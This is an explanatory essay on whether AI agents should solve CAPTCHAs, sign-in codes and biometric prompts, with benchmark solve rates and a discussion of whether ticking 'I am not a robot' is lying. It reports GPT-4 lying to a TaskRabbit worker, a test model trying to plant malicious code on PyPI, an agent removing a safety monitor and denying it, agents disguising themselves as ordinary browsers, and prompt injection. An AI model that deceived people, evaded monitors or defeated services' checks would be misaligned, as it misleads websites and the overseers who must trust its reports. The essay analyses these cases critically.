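# Should AI agents complete two-factor, biometric and CAPTCHA checks themselves?

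## What a CAPTCHA, a sign-in code and a fingerprint prompt are meant to prove

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for a user by operating websites, apps or programming interfaces. For example, a user might ask an agent to find a flight and pay with a saved card, and the agent may run into three checks. Before the airline's site shows any fares, it presents a CAPTCHA, an automated test meant to let people through and stop software. When the agent opens the user's frequent-flyer account, the airline emails a one-time code, which works once and expires within minutes. At payment, the bank sends a prompt to the user's phone asking for a fingerprint or face scan. The airline and the bank are both services, meaning that they set a check and rely on its result. Each chose its check assuming that a person would complete it.

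That assumption weakened during 2026. 字母榜's Chinese article *验证码拦不住个人Agent了* (roughly, "sign-in codes no longer stop personal agents", 2026) describes how one user's travel arrangements stalled in late September. The user had given the job to a dot, one of OpenAI's always-on consumer agents. When a site emailed a code, the dot did not fetch it, although it had access to the mailbox. Since 8 November, dots have been able to read such codes and enter them if the user agrees. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

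### Four things a service may want to know

A service may want to know that the visitor is human, that the visitor is the account holder, that the holder is present now, and that the holder intends this particular action. Some of these can be true when others are false. A thief with a stolen password is human but isn't the holder. A script that downloads the holder's bank statements every night acts for the right person, but that person isn't present. A holder who taps "approve" to silence a buzzing phone is present but may not know what the tap allowed.

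A CAPTCHA tests only whether the visitor is human. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003), in *CAPTCHA*, defined it as a program that generates and grades tests which most people can pass and current computer programs cannot. In their formal definition, at least a share α of people must pass with a probability above β, and any program that passes with a probability above η must amount to a solution of some AI problem that researchers agree is hard. A pass is therefore evidence of a human only while that problem stays unsolved. As long as people do better than programs, a service can widen the gap by repeating the test. A program that passes one time in ten will pass twice in a row only one time in a hundred. Repeating the test no longer helps once programs do as well as people. Von Ahn and colleagues noted that many AI researchers expected every such problem to be solved eventually, and they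 proposed switching to new problems as the old ones were solved.

The paper lists uses for CAPTCHAs that serve two purposes, preventing high-volume abuse and keeping software out altogether. Its first example of abuse is a poll that the website Slashdot ran in November 1999 on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. The paper also mentions spam, bots that opened thousands of free email accounts a minute, and programs that guess passwords by trying every possibility. All of these do harm through volume, which an agent booking one seat for one customer does not. The paper also lists blocking search-engine crawlers from sites whose owners do not want them, and there the objection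 is to any automated visit, however few there are. Much of the current dispute over agents is about which of these two purposes a given CAPTCHA serves.

A one-time code is evidence that the visitor is the account holder, because it shows that they have something the holder has. It doesn't directly show that the visitor is human. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets out the sign-in rules that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issues for government services. In the usual arrangement, the service generates a random code of at least six digits and sends it to the user's phone over a separate channel. The user types the code into the sign-in page, and the service accepts it only once, within ten minutes.

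Copying a sign-in code by hand gives more assurance that the person is "actively participating in the session" than pressing "approve" does. NIST no longer accepts an older method in which the user compared two codes and pressed "approve", because attackers sent so many requests that people approved one to make them stop. A correct code is evidence that the user has the phone or mailbox. The copying is the basis for inferring that the user is also present and wants to sign in, so that inference is unsupported if software does the copying.

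With a fingerprint or face prompt, the phone usually compares the print or face itself and sends the service only the result. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the web standard behind passkeys (cryptographic keys that replace passwords), distinguishes three things. A test of user presence, typically a touch, gives a yes or no result. User verification, by fingerprint, face or PIN, is meant to distinguish one individual from another. User consent means that the user agrees with the request, which includes reading and understanding the prompt. A fingerprint is good evidence of the first two but only suggests the third, because people can touch a sensor without reading the prompt. How strongly it suggests consent depends on whether the screen said "Sign in?" or gave the airline's name and the fare. A face scan is weaker evidence of consent because a phone's front camera can capture a face while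 its owner is doing something else, so Temoshok and colleagues require a separate action, such as a tap, before a face scan counts as intent.

Intent in their sense also means only the intent to sign in, not to make a purchase ten minutes later. The rule exists to stop malware from using someone's key without that person's knowledge.

### The three factors, and why two must be independent

NIST's *Glossary* lists the three standard authentication factors, or kinds of proof of identity: something you know, such as a password; something you have, such as a phone that receives codes; and something you are, such as a fingerprint. For anything above its basic level of assurance, NIST requires two different factors. A password and a PIN do not qualify, since both are things the user knows. A fingerprint counts only when used with a physical device.

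Requiring two factors makes a break-in much less likely only if the factors are independent. Suppose thieves get a given customer's password one time in a hundred, and the customer's phone one time in a hundred. If the two thefts are unrelated, they get both one time in ten thousand. But if the code goes to a mailbox that opens with the same password, the chance is still one in a hundred, and the second step only delays them. Temoshok and colleagues forbid sending sign-in codes by email partly for this reason, since a password alone may open the mailbox, and partly because attackers can intercept or reroute mail. Their rules do not bind airlines or shops, many of which email codes. Payment law in the EU and the UK does require two independent factors, which it calls strong customer authentication.

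An agent can undo this independence without any theft. If it can use the saved password and read the mailbox, whoever controls the agent has both. The guidelines offer little help because they cover stolen credentials and expressly exclude those a user shares willingly. According to the guidelines, few technical controls can detect or prevent such sharing. It is very hard for the airline to tell a user who gives an agent a password and mailbox access from one who signs in personally.

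### Signing in is not permission

Authentication establishes that whoever makes a request is the account holder. Authorisation is permission for a particular action. Services often treat the first as proof of the second, which can allow a long-known attack called cross-site request forgery. In NIST's description, a customer signs in to a bank, leaves the window open and clicks a malicious link in an email, which triggers a large transfer through the open session. The bank has identified the customer correctly, but the customer did not authorise the transfer.

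Agents widen that gap because they work inside open sessions for long stretches. Temoshok and colleagues recommend that a two-factor session last no more than 24 hours, or one hour without activity, so even a service that follows this advice may rely on a proof of presence that is nearly a day old. A ChatGPT dot asks for approval before it uses a saved login. It then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026).

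Prompt injection is text planted in a page or message that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. If the agent is in a signed-in session, the attacker then acts with the user's access. Xcelcor reports that OpenAI says its protections reduce this risk but do not remove it.

### What an agent can do at a check

An agent operates a browser in a loop. Software sends the current page to the model as a screenshot or text, the model picks a next step, such as clicking or typing, and the software carries it out and sends back the new page. The browser may run on the AI company's computers. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a feature of this kind, in which the model moves through pages, fills in fields and should ask the user before any step that is hard to undo or commits money. The agent may also work in the user's own browser, where it can inherit access to every account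 the user is signed in to. Some cloud agents digitally sign their traffic, but *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) warned managers of public services and businesses that other agents may look just like ordinary logged-in customers.

When a check appears, an agent can complete it. 字母榜 reports that in early November a user of OpenAI's coding agent Codex described the model offering to solve a website's human-verification test, then doing so once the user agreed.

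An agent can stop and hand the check over to the user. In a test described in MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer took control of the remote browser at the login page of an Apple dashboard, got through several rounds of a CAPTCHA and signed in. The agent then collected the data he wanted. Handover preserves what the check is meant to prove at that moment, but doesn't guarantee it for the hours afterwards. The reviewer found that the cloud browser was still signed in when he moved from his phone to his Mac.

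The agent can instead present its own delegated credential, which shows that it acts for a named user within stated limits. This works only if the service accepts such credentials.

| Check | What the service infers from a pass | What still follows if an agent passed it |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | A person is at the other end, so this is not one of a thousand automated requests | Some software can solve this puzzle. Whether a person sent it, and how many copies are running, remains open |
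| One-time code | The account holder has the phone or mailbox to hand, is there now and wants to sign in | The agent can reach the place where the code arrived, because the user gave it access or because someone took that access |
| Fingerprint or face prompt | The enrolled person is at the device now and agrees to what the screen shows | Whatever holds the account's key reported a successful check. Whether anyone touched a sensor depends on who or what controls that key |

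For the fingerprint prompt in the last row, the service receives a signed message, not the fingerprint itself. W3C allows the component that signs the message to be software on a general-purpose computer, so an agent may be able to complete this check without a finger.

### The main answers

Some institutions tell customers to keep their credentials from agents. Bank of America warned users in early November 2026 never to share user IDs and passwords with agents, according to Smalley (2026), in *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats*. Companies with such rules cite the risk that credentials will leak. This is the simplest rule to follow, but a rule about passwords alone does not cover an agent that starts work after the customer has signed in personally.

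With OpenAI's dots, by contrast, the user's permission is enough. The user can let a dot enter an emailed code once or every time from then on. The reasoning is that the account and the mailbox belong to the user, who may delegate an errand to software as freely as to a spouse. Existing standards are fairly relaxed about spouses sharing access. W3C accepts that several people may use one account, and NIST's guidelines advise public-facing services not to stop a family from receiving its codes on one shared phone.

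How far a user's permission goes depends on whom the check protects. A sign-in code mainly protects the account holder, who therefore has some standing to waive it, at least when the bank would not bear the loss from fraud. A CAPTCHA on a poll protects the poll from its voters, so a voter cannot waive it by agreeing to let a bot vote for them.

This is also the best reason to ask the service's permission. On 11 November, United (2026) took that position for its flights, announcing that it would bar "unauthorized" third-party personal agents from its own platforms and from bookings through travel agencies. The wording leaves room for agents that the airline approves. Some of its reasons concern security and unintended purchases. Another concerns check-in, where, by United's account, US rules require a human to acknowledge that the bags contain no banned substances such as explosives. An agent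 could tick that box even though it did not pack the bags. The ban is difficult to enforce because an agent in the customer's own browser closely resembles the customer.

The remaining option is to replace the check. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards, says in *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* that current sign-in methods assume direct human interaction and give services no consistent way to verify what a user intended. It is still developing specifications for agents to sign in without holding the user's raw credentials. Loosemore proposes that a service check three things for every consequential request: who operates the agent, whether the person's permission covers this exact action and is still valid, and whether the action stays within the service's own limits. The service would also ask the person again before anything unusual or irreversible.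 The limits and the extra confirmation work even if an agent discloses nothing about itself. For the trip, the bank would show the airline and the fare on the user's phone and wait for an answer, regardless of who or what submitted the booking.

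## How well AI models solve CAPTCHAs

Many studies since 2025 have compared how often people and software pass CAPTCHAs, and software now matches people on many common puzzles. By June 2026, the best model in one broad test solved 79% of the puzzles. In July, researchers reported that paid solving services passed nearly every commercial puzzle tested. A few puzzle types still stop almost all agents. The most widely used system shows visitors no puzzle, so puzzle-solving skill hardly matters there.

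### Models from 2025

*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 225 puzzles of 20 types, such as rotating a picture, counting dice or clicking icons in a given order. It leaves out distorted text and plain image sorting because simple recognition software could already handle both. Nine models were tested in a real browser with the same agent software. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 40%, followed by GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 25% each. Each model tried each type only once, so one lucky guess could raise its score by about five points.

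o3 sometimes understood a puzzle and still missed. In a task that called for a dot at the end of a path, it identified the right goal but kept clicking near the centre of the picture.

*Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* reports that Halligan, an agent that researchers built specifically for CAPTCHAs and presented at a security conference in August 2025, solved 1,577 of 2,600 challenges of 26 types, or 60.7%. It came close on 280 of the 1,023 it failed, for example by getting one character wrong or leaving a slider a few pixels off. Halligan was also about as fast as a person. It took a median of 4.5 seconds to work out a solution and 6.3 seconds to carry it out, while people needed between 3.1 and 42 seconds.

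Both of those tests used copies of puzzles. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* (2025) tested three models on the real reCAPTCHA v2, which asks visitors to pick out the squares with traffic lights or crosswalks, on Google's demonstration page. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of its trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. There were 75 trials, so if each model had 25, Claude passed only one more than Gemini. The instructions allowed five challenges per trial, and the models solved individual challenges much less often. Claude solved 47% of the fixed grids, 21% of those that replace each clicked picture with a new one, and none of those in which one object spreads over several squares. Roundtable sells a rival way of detecting bots, so it benefits if puzzles look weak, but these scores are in line with the other tests of the time.

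Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, tested seven models on 18 of the Open CaptchaWorld types without a browser. Each model received the picture and the instruction and returned an answer. The average success rate was 42%, and GPT-5 reached about 60%. The models averaged more than 40% on 11 types, such as picking out an animal, but mostly stayed below 20% on six others, which include counting dice and clicking icons in order. Most of the hard types require an exact position, a correct count or a correct order. GPT-5 often described the right spot but gave coordinates just outside the permitted area.

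Websites usually let a visitor try again, which helps a weak solver. If each try succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − q)^k. A model that passes 40% of the time therefore has a 78% chance of getting through within three tries, and a model that passes 60% of the time has a 94% chance.

However, a model's repeated tries may not be independent. *MCA-Bench* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found that extra tries barely helped. On one kind of picture grid, Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved 82.0% after two tries and 82.5% after five. A model that misreads a picture once tends to misread it again, so a retry helps much more if the site shows a new puzzle.

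Wu, Xue and colleagues trained a small open model separately for each of 20 types of CAPTCHA and tested it on 4,000 puzzles. It beat people on seven of the types. On distorted words, it scored 98.5% and people scored 84.0%. But it solved only 1.5% of the puzzles that require swapping two misplaced tiles, while people solved 80.5%.

A model's overall success rate depends on which CAPTCHAs it meets. In *MirrorCAPTCHA*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found CAPTCHAs on 2,095 of about 10,000 popular websites and sorted them into 18 types. They estimated how often each type comes up by simulating visitors who follow links at random, and weighted the models' scores by those frequencies. Two kinds of picture grid made up 71% of the simulated encounters. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40% overall, and a small model that the team had trained on 370,000 artificial puzzles scored 50%. Gemini solved 64% of the grids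 with nine separate pictures but only 15% of those that cut one image into 16 squares. It usually chose most of the squares correctly on the 16-square grids, but real sites don't accept partly correct answers.

### Newer models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced all of these models, so the scores above are out of date. Two papers from the first half of 2026 tested the newer models and reported almost opposite results.

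*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (February 2026) introduced puzzles designed to defeat agents. People solved 98.8% of them on the first try. The best agent, running on GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%, and agents running on Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did worse. *HLL* (June 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 79.2% of a set of basic interactive puzzles and GPT-5.4 solved 70.4%. In another comparison in the paper, the same two models scored 62% and 37%.

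Designers can still produce puzzles that people find easy and agents find nearly impossible. It is less clear how long such puzzles keep working once they are widely used. Schneier (2026), in *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*, quotes the abstract of a September paper about a solver that learns from the puzzles it encounters. The solver scored 85.4% across 16 classes of puzzle. In a simulated year, the CAPTCHA operator changed its images every month to defeat the solver, and the solver recovered every time. That result comes only from a simulation, but it suggests that a single redesign is unlikely to keep software out for long.

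In *Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM*, an August study from Bern, Fehrensen and Hubler (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4o on ten puzzles of each of three types, taken from working darknet sites. Gemini found the one open circle among closed ones in all ten cases, turned a picture to the right angle in seven, and picked out the insects in all ten. GPT-4o solved two, one and eight, respectively. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its scores are weak evidence about OpenAI's current models. Fehrensen and Hubler chose it because newer OpenAI models do not let researchers fix the setting that controls randomness.

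Ten puzzles is also a very small sample, since a model with a true pass rate of 70% would solve all ten about 3% of the time. Two of the three types, circle and rotation puzzles, did not require an AI model, because conventional image software solved all of them. It took six milliseconds to solve a rotation puzzle, while Gemini took 67 seconds. Von Ahn and colleagues define a CAPTCHA as a test that rests on an unsolved AI problem, and these two types hardly meet that definition.

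The newest models in these tests date from spring 2026. Later models probably do better, but these scores are not a precise measure of how well today's agents perform.

### Why the scores differ so much

Much of the spread in solve rates comes from differences between the puzzles. In *HLL*, GPT-5.4 solved every puzzle in five of the ten families but only 22% in its worst family. A test with a few more puzzles from one family would have given it a very different overall score.

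A model's score also depends on the software around it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25% on the Open CaptchaWorld puzzles when it had to operate a browser, and about 50% on mostly the same types when it only had to state the answer. Halligan, which relied partly on GPT-4o, scored about ten times as high as the 5.7% GPT-4o achieved in Open CaptchaWorld with general-purpose agent software. The puzzles were different, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Wu, Hu and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison, because they ran one model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same puzzles with two kinds of agent software. It scored 7.8% with the first and 23.6% with the second. The first treats a picture as a single object and cannot click on anything inside it, so every model that used it scored zero on six of the 18 puzzle types. A developer could add that feature without improving the model.

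Tests also differ in how many steps they allow. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) allowed most agents five steps per puzzle, or eight for picture grids and puzzles with several pages, but put no limit on Halligan. Real websites set limits in seconds, which puts models that think for a long time at a disadvantage. Roundtable says this is the main reason for GPT-5's low score, since the model clicked and unclicked the same squares until the challenge timed out.

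Even a very strong model can fail a CAPTCHA by being too slow. In a test of hacking skills at Anthropic, evaluators accidentally gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model set out to plant malicious code on PyPI, a public index of Python software, and first had to open an account there. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA* (roughly, "Anthropic finds that rogue AI agents hate CAPTCHA") that the model spent hundreds of pages of a 1,022-page transcript on the sign-up form's CAPTCHA. Schneier (2026) writes in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* that it went over the same pictures for so long that one challenge expired.

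Dellinger (2026), in *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs*, concluded from the episode that such models cannot solve CAPTCHAs efficiently. One run on one site is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and the model did eventually upload its package. Still, a check that delays an attacker for hours is useful to a service, even if the attacker eventually gets through.

### Checks without a puzzle

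All the scores so far measure how well software solves visible puzzles, but Google's reCAPTCHA v3 shows no puzzle. It monitors the browser and the visitor's behaviour in the background and gives the session a score between 0 and 1. The website decides how to handle low scores, and by default it treats anything under 0.5 as suspect. Cloudflare's Turnstile also works mostly in the background, and visitors have at most a box to tick.

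In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) checked the landing pages of 350,174 popular websites for the four main CAPTCHA systems and found at least one on 35,786. Two thirds of those sites used reCAPTCHA v3 and a quarter used v2. The true number of sites is higher, because CAPTCHAs usually appear on sign-up and payment pages. Google has since moved both versions into a broader fraud-prevention product, but the checks work as before.

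The team then ran live tests on its own websites, which it had protected with the commercial systems. Seven paid solving services, which use human workers, software or both, made 100 attempts at each system they supported. They passed every reCAPTCHA v2 and Turnstile check. One service passed only 58% of checks on the harder setting of hCaptcha, another puzzle system. On reCAPTCHA v3, which gives services no puzzle to solve, their success rates ranged from 0 to 63% and averaged 23%.

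Off-the-shelf AI agents did no better as a group. Of the six the team tried, only one passed reCAPTCHA v3 consistently. Perplexity's Comet browser scored zero because it declined to fill in the login forms, citing concerns about bypassing authentication. Its score therefore doesn't measure its ability to solve CAPTCHAs.

The strength of the AI model had almost no effect on whether agents passed reCAPTCHA v3 in a browser session it already trusted. Agents completed the login form in 55% to 99% of attempts, depending on the model, but every completed login passed the check with a score of 0.9 or more. A high score thus shows that the session looks like an ordinary customer's. An agent that works in its user's own browser may look that way because the session is an ordinary customer's. The check can still catch a crude script, but the service cannot use it to tell whether the customer or the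 customer's agent is at work.

Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared five silent checks, including reCAPTCHA v3 and Turnstile, and found significant differences in how well they detect agents. One of the five is Roundtable's own product, Proof of Human, so any ranking from that comparison needs independent confirmation.

### How likely is it that a visitor who passed is human?

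The answer depends on three rates. Let p be the human share of all visitors, h the pass rate of people and a the pass rate of agents. Among the visitors who pass, the human share is

hp / (hp + a(1 − p)).

Open CaptchaWorld reports success rates of 93.3% for people and 40% for agents. At those rates, if 500 people and 500 agents visit a site, about 467 people and 200 agents pass the CAPTCHA, so 70% of those who get through are human. If agents passed 94% of the time, 470 of them would get through, and the human share would be about 50%, the same as before the check.

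| Agents' pass rate | Human share after the check, if people are 90% of visitors | If people are 50% | If people are 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 95% | 70% | 21% |
| 79% | 91% | 54% | 12% |
| 94% | 90% | 50% | 10% |

These rates come from different tests, so the table illustrates how the human share changes but doesn't estimate it for any real site. The 93.3% and the 40% are from Luo and colleagues. The 79% is Claude Opus 4.6's score on other puzzles in *HLL*. The 94% is roughly what an agent with a 60% pass rate would reach in three independent tries. People would also get three tries, which would raise their pass rate to nearly 100% and bring the human share to 52%.

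Services do not know how much of their traffic comes from AI agents. Bot-detection systems count only traffic that declares itself automated or matches a known pattern, so an agent that browses like a person may not show up in the statistics (Fortune, 2026).

On some puzzles, passing is slight evidence that the visitor is not human. In MCA-Bench, people read 84.0% of the distorted words correctly and the trained model read 98.5%. If equal numbers of people and models tried, only 46% of those who passed would be people. Making the puzzles harder risks lowering the pass rate for people as well as for AI, and some disabled visitors would be affected first.

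### What a CAPTCHA still does

Even a CAPTCHA that fails to tell humans from bots adds a cost to each automated request. Ousat and colleagues tested seven solving services, which charged between $0.10 and $5 per 1,000 challenges, with median solving times from about 14 to 93 seconds, depending on the system. General-purpose AI models were not obviously cheaper, at least in 2025. Wang and colleagues put the cost of a successful solve with GPT-5 at under ten cents for the easier types and 10 to 100 times as much for the hard ones, while older studies found that human solvers charged 0.5 to 2 cents.

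Whether such a price deters an attacker depends on what each request is worth to them. Bots once opened thousands of free email accounts a minute. At 1,000 a minute, solving services would charge between $144 and $7,200 a day. That could ruin a spammer who earns a hundredth of a cent per account, but it is a minor expense for someone trying stolen passwords on bank accounts. Ousat and colleagues cite an analysis of 22 groups that test stolen passwords in bulk, in which 65% of the attacks used solving services.

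With silent scoring, an attacker has to obtain a session that the system trusts, but can then use it repeatedly. In tests, Ousat and colleagues found that reCAPTCHA v3 added no measurable cost to further attempts from such a session. They recommend that services tie trust to something an attacker can't easily move, such as a particular device, and treat a solved challenge as weak evidence.

Half a cent and a minute's wait won't stop an agent that books a single seat. Letting this agent through does little harm if the airline only wants to limit bulk traffic, because the thousandth request still costs as much as the first. If the airline wants to keep all software off its site, it needs a rule it can enforce without relying on CAPTCHAs.

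## Whether an agent that ticks "I am not a robot" is lying

In July 2025, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a Reddit user posted screenshots of it ticking a "Verify you are human" box, which Cloudflare runs for other companies' websites. The agent narrated its steps, and PC Gamer's headline quoted what it wrote for this one: *'This step is necessary to prove I'm not a bot'*. Futurism described the agent as passing the test by identifying itself as human. The site appeared to be a link converter, so little was at stake. The OECD's *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns* (2025), an entry in a public log of AI incidents, classes the episode as a hazard because it had caused no harm.

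The narration went only to the user, who could watch the agent's browser in a window. The website received a click and whatever data the browser revealed. EnterpriseAM explains that Cloudflare weighs mouse movements, the timing of the click, technical details of the browser and the reputation of the internet address, as well as the click itself. The agent was open with the user, but whether it lied to the website depends on what, if anything, it asserted by clicking.

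### A clear lie in 2023

An older episode is easier to judge. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes how the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources for itself. With some help from the researchers, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had told the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it was not a robot and had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA.

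This was a lie by any ordinary definition. The worker asked a direct question, GPT-4 gave an answer that its own written reasoning contradicted, and the worker acted on it. But GPT-4 lied to the worker, not to the website. A human solved the CAPTCHA, as the website required, yet the website still misidentified its visitor.

### What developers tell their agents to do

When OpenAI launched Operator, its first browser agent, in January 2025, the company said it had trained Operator to ask the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs.

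ChatGPT agent, which grew partly out of Operator, came with broader rules about confirmation. OpenAI says in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (17 July 2025) that it trained the agent to ask for confirmation "before finalizing actions that affect the state of the world", such as completing a purchase or sending an email. In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, and in 100% of financial transactions. Ticking a box to load a page does not obviously count as such an action. The card's list of product risks includes planted instructions, mistakes by the agent and harmful requests from users, but not the risk that the agent misleads websites. The card also bars users from bypassing protective measures, including rate limits, in OpenAI's own services, but this rule does not cover the sites an agent visits.

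Dexerto's *ChatGPT has officially passed the ‘I Am Not a Robot’ captcha test* counted bypassing CAPTCHAs among the things the agent "shouldn't be doing yet". If OpenAI still meant the agent to behave as Operator had, the July screenshots show it failing to follow the rule. The Codex case that 字母榜 reported suggests that OpenAI's practice had changed by November 2026, but it is one user's account of what a model did, which is weaker evidence than a written policy.

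Google's October 2025 announcement of its Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model listed "bypassing CAPTCHAs" as a risky action, alongside compromising security and controlling medical devices. Google gave developers controls to stop the model from completing such actions by itself. In one example from Google's developer documentation, the model returns a planned click on "I'm not a robot" with the label "require_confirmation", and the developer's software must get the user's agreement before carrying it out.

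Anthropic's computer-use documentation, first published in October 2024, advised developers to have a human confirm any task that needs "affirmative consent", such as accepting cookies or agreeing to terms of service. It did not mention CAPTCHAs, and developers could reasonably disagree about whether the advice covered them. One reason to think it did is that an agent that ticks the box is also making a statement on someone's behalf.

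If the rule requires a handover, a person ticks the box and "I am not a robot" is true. If it requires only confirmation, the agent ticks the box after the user says yes, and the statement is still false. Confirmation protects the user from surprises but gives the website no information.

### The tick as a false statement

One view is that the agent is lying and that the user's consent cannot excuse it. The sentence beside the box is in the first person, and a visitor asserts it by ticking the box. Only the website could excuse a false tick, because the website is the one being misled. Similarly, an employer cannot give an assistant permission to lie to a bank.

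OpenAI's honesty rules partly support this view. In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the model not to mislead "the user, developer, or third parties", and a website is a third party. The rule covers even white lies. Explicit instructions can override this default but implicit ones cannot, so "book me a flight" does not license a false tick, but "tick the box for me" might. OpenAI adds that people who use its models to mislead others may be breaking its usage policies, which shifts some of the responsibility to the user. Even if an explicit instruction brings the tick within OpenAI's rules, the website may still have been misled.

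OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Honesty and transparency are now one of five main values, and they mean being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Users can still explicitly override principles set at the user level, and the 2025 edition placed its rule against lying at that level.

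Mowshowitz also points out a new instruction that the model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. This seems to rule out hiring a worker to solve a CAPTCHA that the model may not solve itself. It is less clear whether the instruction covers restrictions set by a website rather than by OpenAI, a developer or the user. Models also may not always follow the Spec. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, and that a week before the revision it disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

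On the false-statement view, a human assistant who ticks the box for an employer isn't lying, which is right: neither of them is a robot, so the sentence is true whichever of them "I" refers to. But on the same view, a worker at a paid solving service who ticks boxes all day for someone's bots isn't lying either, because that worker is also human, even though the website's operator is misled every time. So the operator must care about something other than the literal truth of the sentence.

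If the only objection to an agent ticking the box is that the statement is false, then an agent that makes a thousand visits at once does the same wrong as an agent that books one seat, just a thousand times over. Most website owners would see a much bigger difference between the two than the number of false statements.

Another problem with the view is that whether an agent lies would depend on the checkbox's label. "I'm not a robot" is a statement that can be true or false, while "Verify you are human", the label in the July screenshots, is an instruction. It would be odd if clicking in the same place for the same reason were a lie on one website and not on another.

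### The tick as a gate

Others would say that ticking the box is just how a visitor gets into the site, and that nobody treats it as testimony. On this view, a real person wanted the visit, and that is all the website's owner can fairly ask. Cloudflare's method lends this some support, because the company would not need to study mouse movements if it believed the tick. People also routinely tick "I have read the terms" without reading them, and few would call that lying.

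Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, ticking the box might not count as lying if websites don't expect the tick to be truthful. The rules let the model invent government statistics for a satirical article, because that isn't lying when the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. They also let it answer "how are you" naturally when nobody is likely to mistake it for a person.

I think this is too generous to the agent.

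A website can check a claim and still care whether it is true. A lender that verifies an applicant's income still expects an honest figure, and a false one is still a lie. The terms-of-service box is a poor comparison because the company wants acceptance, which the customer gives by ticking the box even without reading the terms. A human check, however, is useful to the website only if the answer is true.

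An agent can also deceive without stating anything. If it moves the mouse along a slightly wobbly path so that Cloudflare's software will take it for a person, it is giving false evidence, which would be just as misleading if there were no box to tick. But an agent whose traffic carries a signature identifying it as an agent has hidden very little, even if it ticks the box. OpenAI's 2025 wording covers disguise less well than false statements, because it defines lying by omission as withholding information that would change the user's understanding of the truth, and in these cases the user already has that information.

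The claim that a real person wanted the visit rules out software that nobody sent. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reports one such case, in which a CAPTCHA delayed an Anthropic model that was acting outside its authorised test. The claim is true of the human assistant, whose employer wanted the visit, but it is also true of the agent that makes a thousand visits, if its user wanted all thousand. The students who flooded the Slashdot poll also wanted every one of their votes. A person's wish may be necessary to justify the tick, but it isn't enough.

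### What the service is trying to keep out

The remaining view is that whether the tick misleads a service depends on what the service uses the answer for. If an airline uses the check only to limit bulk traffic, an agent that books one seat gives it a false impression, but not about anything the airline was trying to find out. But a false tick on a poll corrupts the result.

This view fits the hard cases better. The assistant who books a flight for an employer does nothing wrong, but one who casts a second vote on an employer's behalf does, even though every tick was true. The solving-service worker helps defeat the check despite being human. The thousand visits are worse than the single visit because they are what the airline set out to prevent.

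The same reasoning applies to checks meant to keep people out. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) proposes a test for platforms meant only for AI agents, with a time limit that software can meet but people cannot. Someone who has an agent pass the test and then posts by hand has told no lie in words, and a real person certainly wanted the visit, but they have still defeated the purpose of the check.

"A thousand visits" can also mean either one user sending a thousand requests or a thousand users sending one each. In the second case, each user can truthfully say that they wanted a single visit, but the website still has to serve all of them. Agents may also raise the total. If 1,000 travellers would each have looked at two airlines' sites in person, but each sends an agent to look at ten, the airlines together get 10,000 visits instead of 2,000 and sell no more seats. A commenter in the Hacker News thread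 *OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent casually clicks through "I am not a robot" verification* wanted an agent to be a "full proxy" as a user, but as a website operator did not want "a mob of bots draining my resources". Websites and the companies that run the agents should limit this traffic, because no single agent can see how many others are visiting.

Judging by purpose is difficult mainly because the agent usually doesn't know what the box is for. The box looks the same on a poll as on a fare search, and reading the site's policies may not help. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that websites refuse agents that declare themselves as AI about one time in five, that most of these refusals appear in no published policy, and that most stop once the agent claims to be an ordinary browser. An agent can therefore lose access by being honest about what it is, even on a site that has never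 said it objects to agents.

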